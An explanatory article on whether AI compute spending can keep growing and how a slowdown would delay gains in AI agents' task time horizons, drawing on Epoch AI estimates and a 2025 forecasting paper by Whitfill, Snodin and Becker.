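In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If all five developers grew that fast from their 38% share, they would need every AI chip in the world by early 2029. They would have to slow down before then, because other users will not give up all their chips.

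The two independent developers are still expanding quickly. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

Once developers' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require the whole industry's spending to grow 2.7-fold a year, assuming compute per dollar rises by 49% a year. Spending would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, or half of projected US GDP. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

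AI would continue to progress even if spending levelled off. Companies would still add chips each year, the chips would keep improving, and developers could train new models with the compute they already had.

### How slower compute growth could delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI agents' time horizons, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the agent can complete with 50% reliability. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

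In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and these need compute too. If Y is the time horizon, C training compute, A algorithmic quality and E experimental compute, then

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

In the second equation, new ideas can become harder to find as algorithms improve. When compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, and F is a power law, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the rate turns fourfold growth a year into twofold.

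Compute therefore contributes in two ways, by making training runs larger and by letting researchers test more ideas. OpenAI's research compute and time horizon have grown at almost the same rate, so in this model the time horizon doubles roughly whenever research compute does. Together with the growth rates above, this relationship gives a rough idea of the effect of a slowdown.

| Growth in developers' research compute | Time horizon doubles every |
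|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year, the pace behind the past trend | 7 months |
| 2.5-fold, in line with sales of new chip capacity | 9 months |
| 1.5-fold, with flat spending and steadily better chips | about 21 months |

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models were trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line. After the researchers allowed for differences in level between models and tests, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% when they corrected for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to flatten slightly at the top of the range.

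They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast from September 2025, in which compute keeps growing at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Agents would first be able to complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they would reach the same milestone seven years later than on the old trend. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

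When the researchers treated human labour as a second input to research, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% rather than 50%. When they instead assumed diminishing returns to compute, as the slight flattening suggested, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

The dates are best read as illustrative, because OpenAI has changed its plans several times since that forecast and its budget may not be typical of other developers. The timing is still plausible, since the leading developers would also start to run out of room to increase their share of world compute around 2028 or 2029.

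### What could offset a slowdown

Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, according to an estimate cited in EPRI's paper. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a similar 3.5-fold improvement a year, but their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

If training compute stopped growing but algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic quality) would grow threefold a year instead of about 12.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over 40% of the old pace. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, however, algorithmic progress would eventually slow too, because researchers would no longer get more compute for experiments each year. The disagreement is about whether new ideas depend mainly on experiments or on researchers.

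AI systems that do research could change the answer. If they improved algorithms fast enough, each generation could build a better successor on the same hardware. Researchers call the extreme case a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues assume it will not happen, so their results are not evidence against it.

Their version with human labour, using the values they give for OpenAI, shows how much help would be necessary. If the growth of compute halved on a logarithmic scale, from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to keep the time horizon on its old trend, compared with the 1.6-fold growth in OpenAI's staff. No company could hire people that fast, but AI agents might supply the equivalent labour. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

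Rising use of agents is weaker evidence of faster research, because writing code is only part of the work. Agents also need chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. The 5.5-fold figure depends on the assumption that extra labour can make up for running fewer experiments. If some ideas can be tested only in large training runs, adding researchers, human or artificial, would help much less.

Alternatively, AI could start to pay for its own expansion, and spending would not slow. If AI raised world GDP by 10% in 2030, the gain would be about $13.5 trillion a year, roughly twice the $6.4 trillion of capex on the 70% trend. Competition would pass much of that gain to customers, but investors could still justify far larger budgets than today's revenue supports.

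Estimates of the gain in a White House report, as described by AI News, range from single-digit increases in GDP to a 20% gain in productivity within a decade, with more extreme scenarios above 45% in the longer term. Even a 20% gain could come too late to sustain the growth in spending if it took the full decade, because on the current trend the five companies' capex would exceed 5% of US GDP as early as 2028. Continued growth would also require spending to produce working capacity quickly, but new chip factories take years to build.
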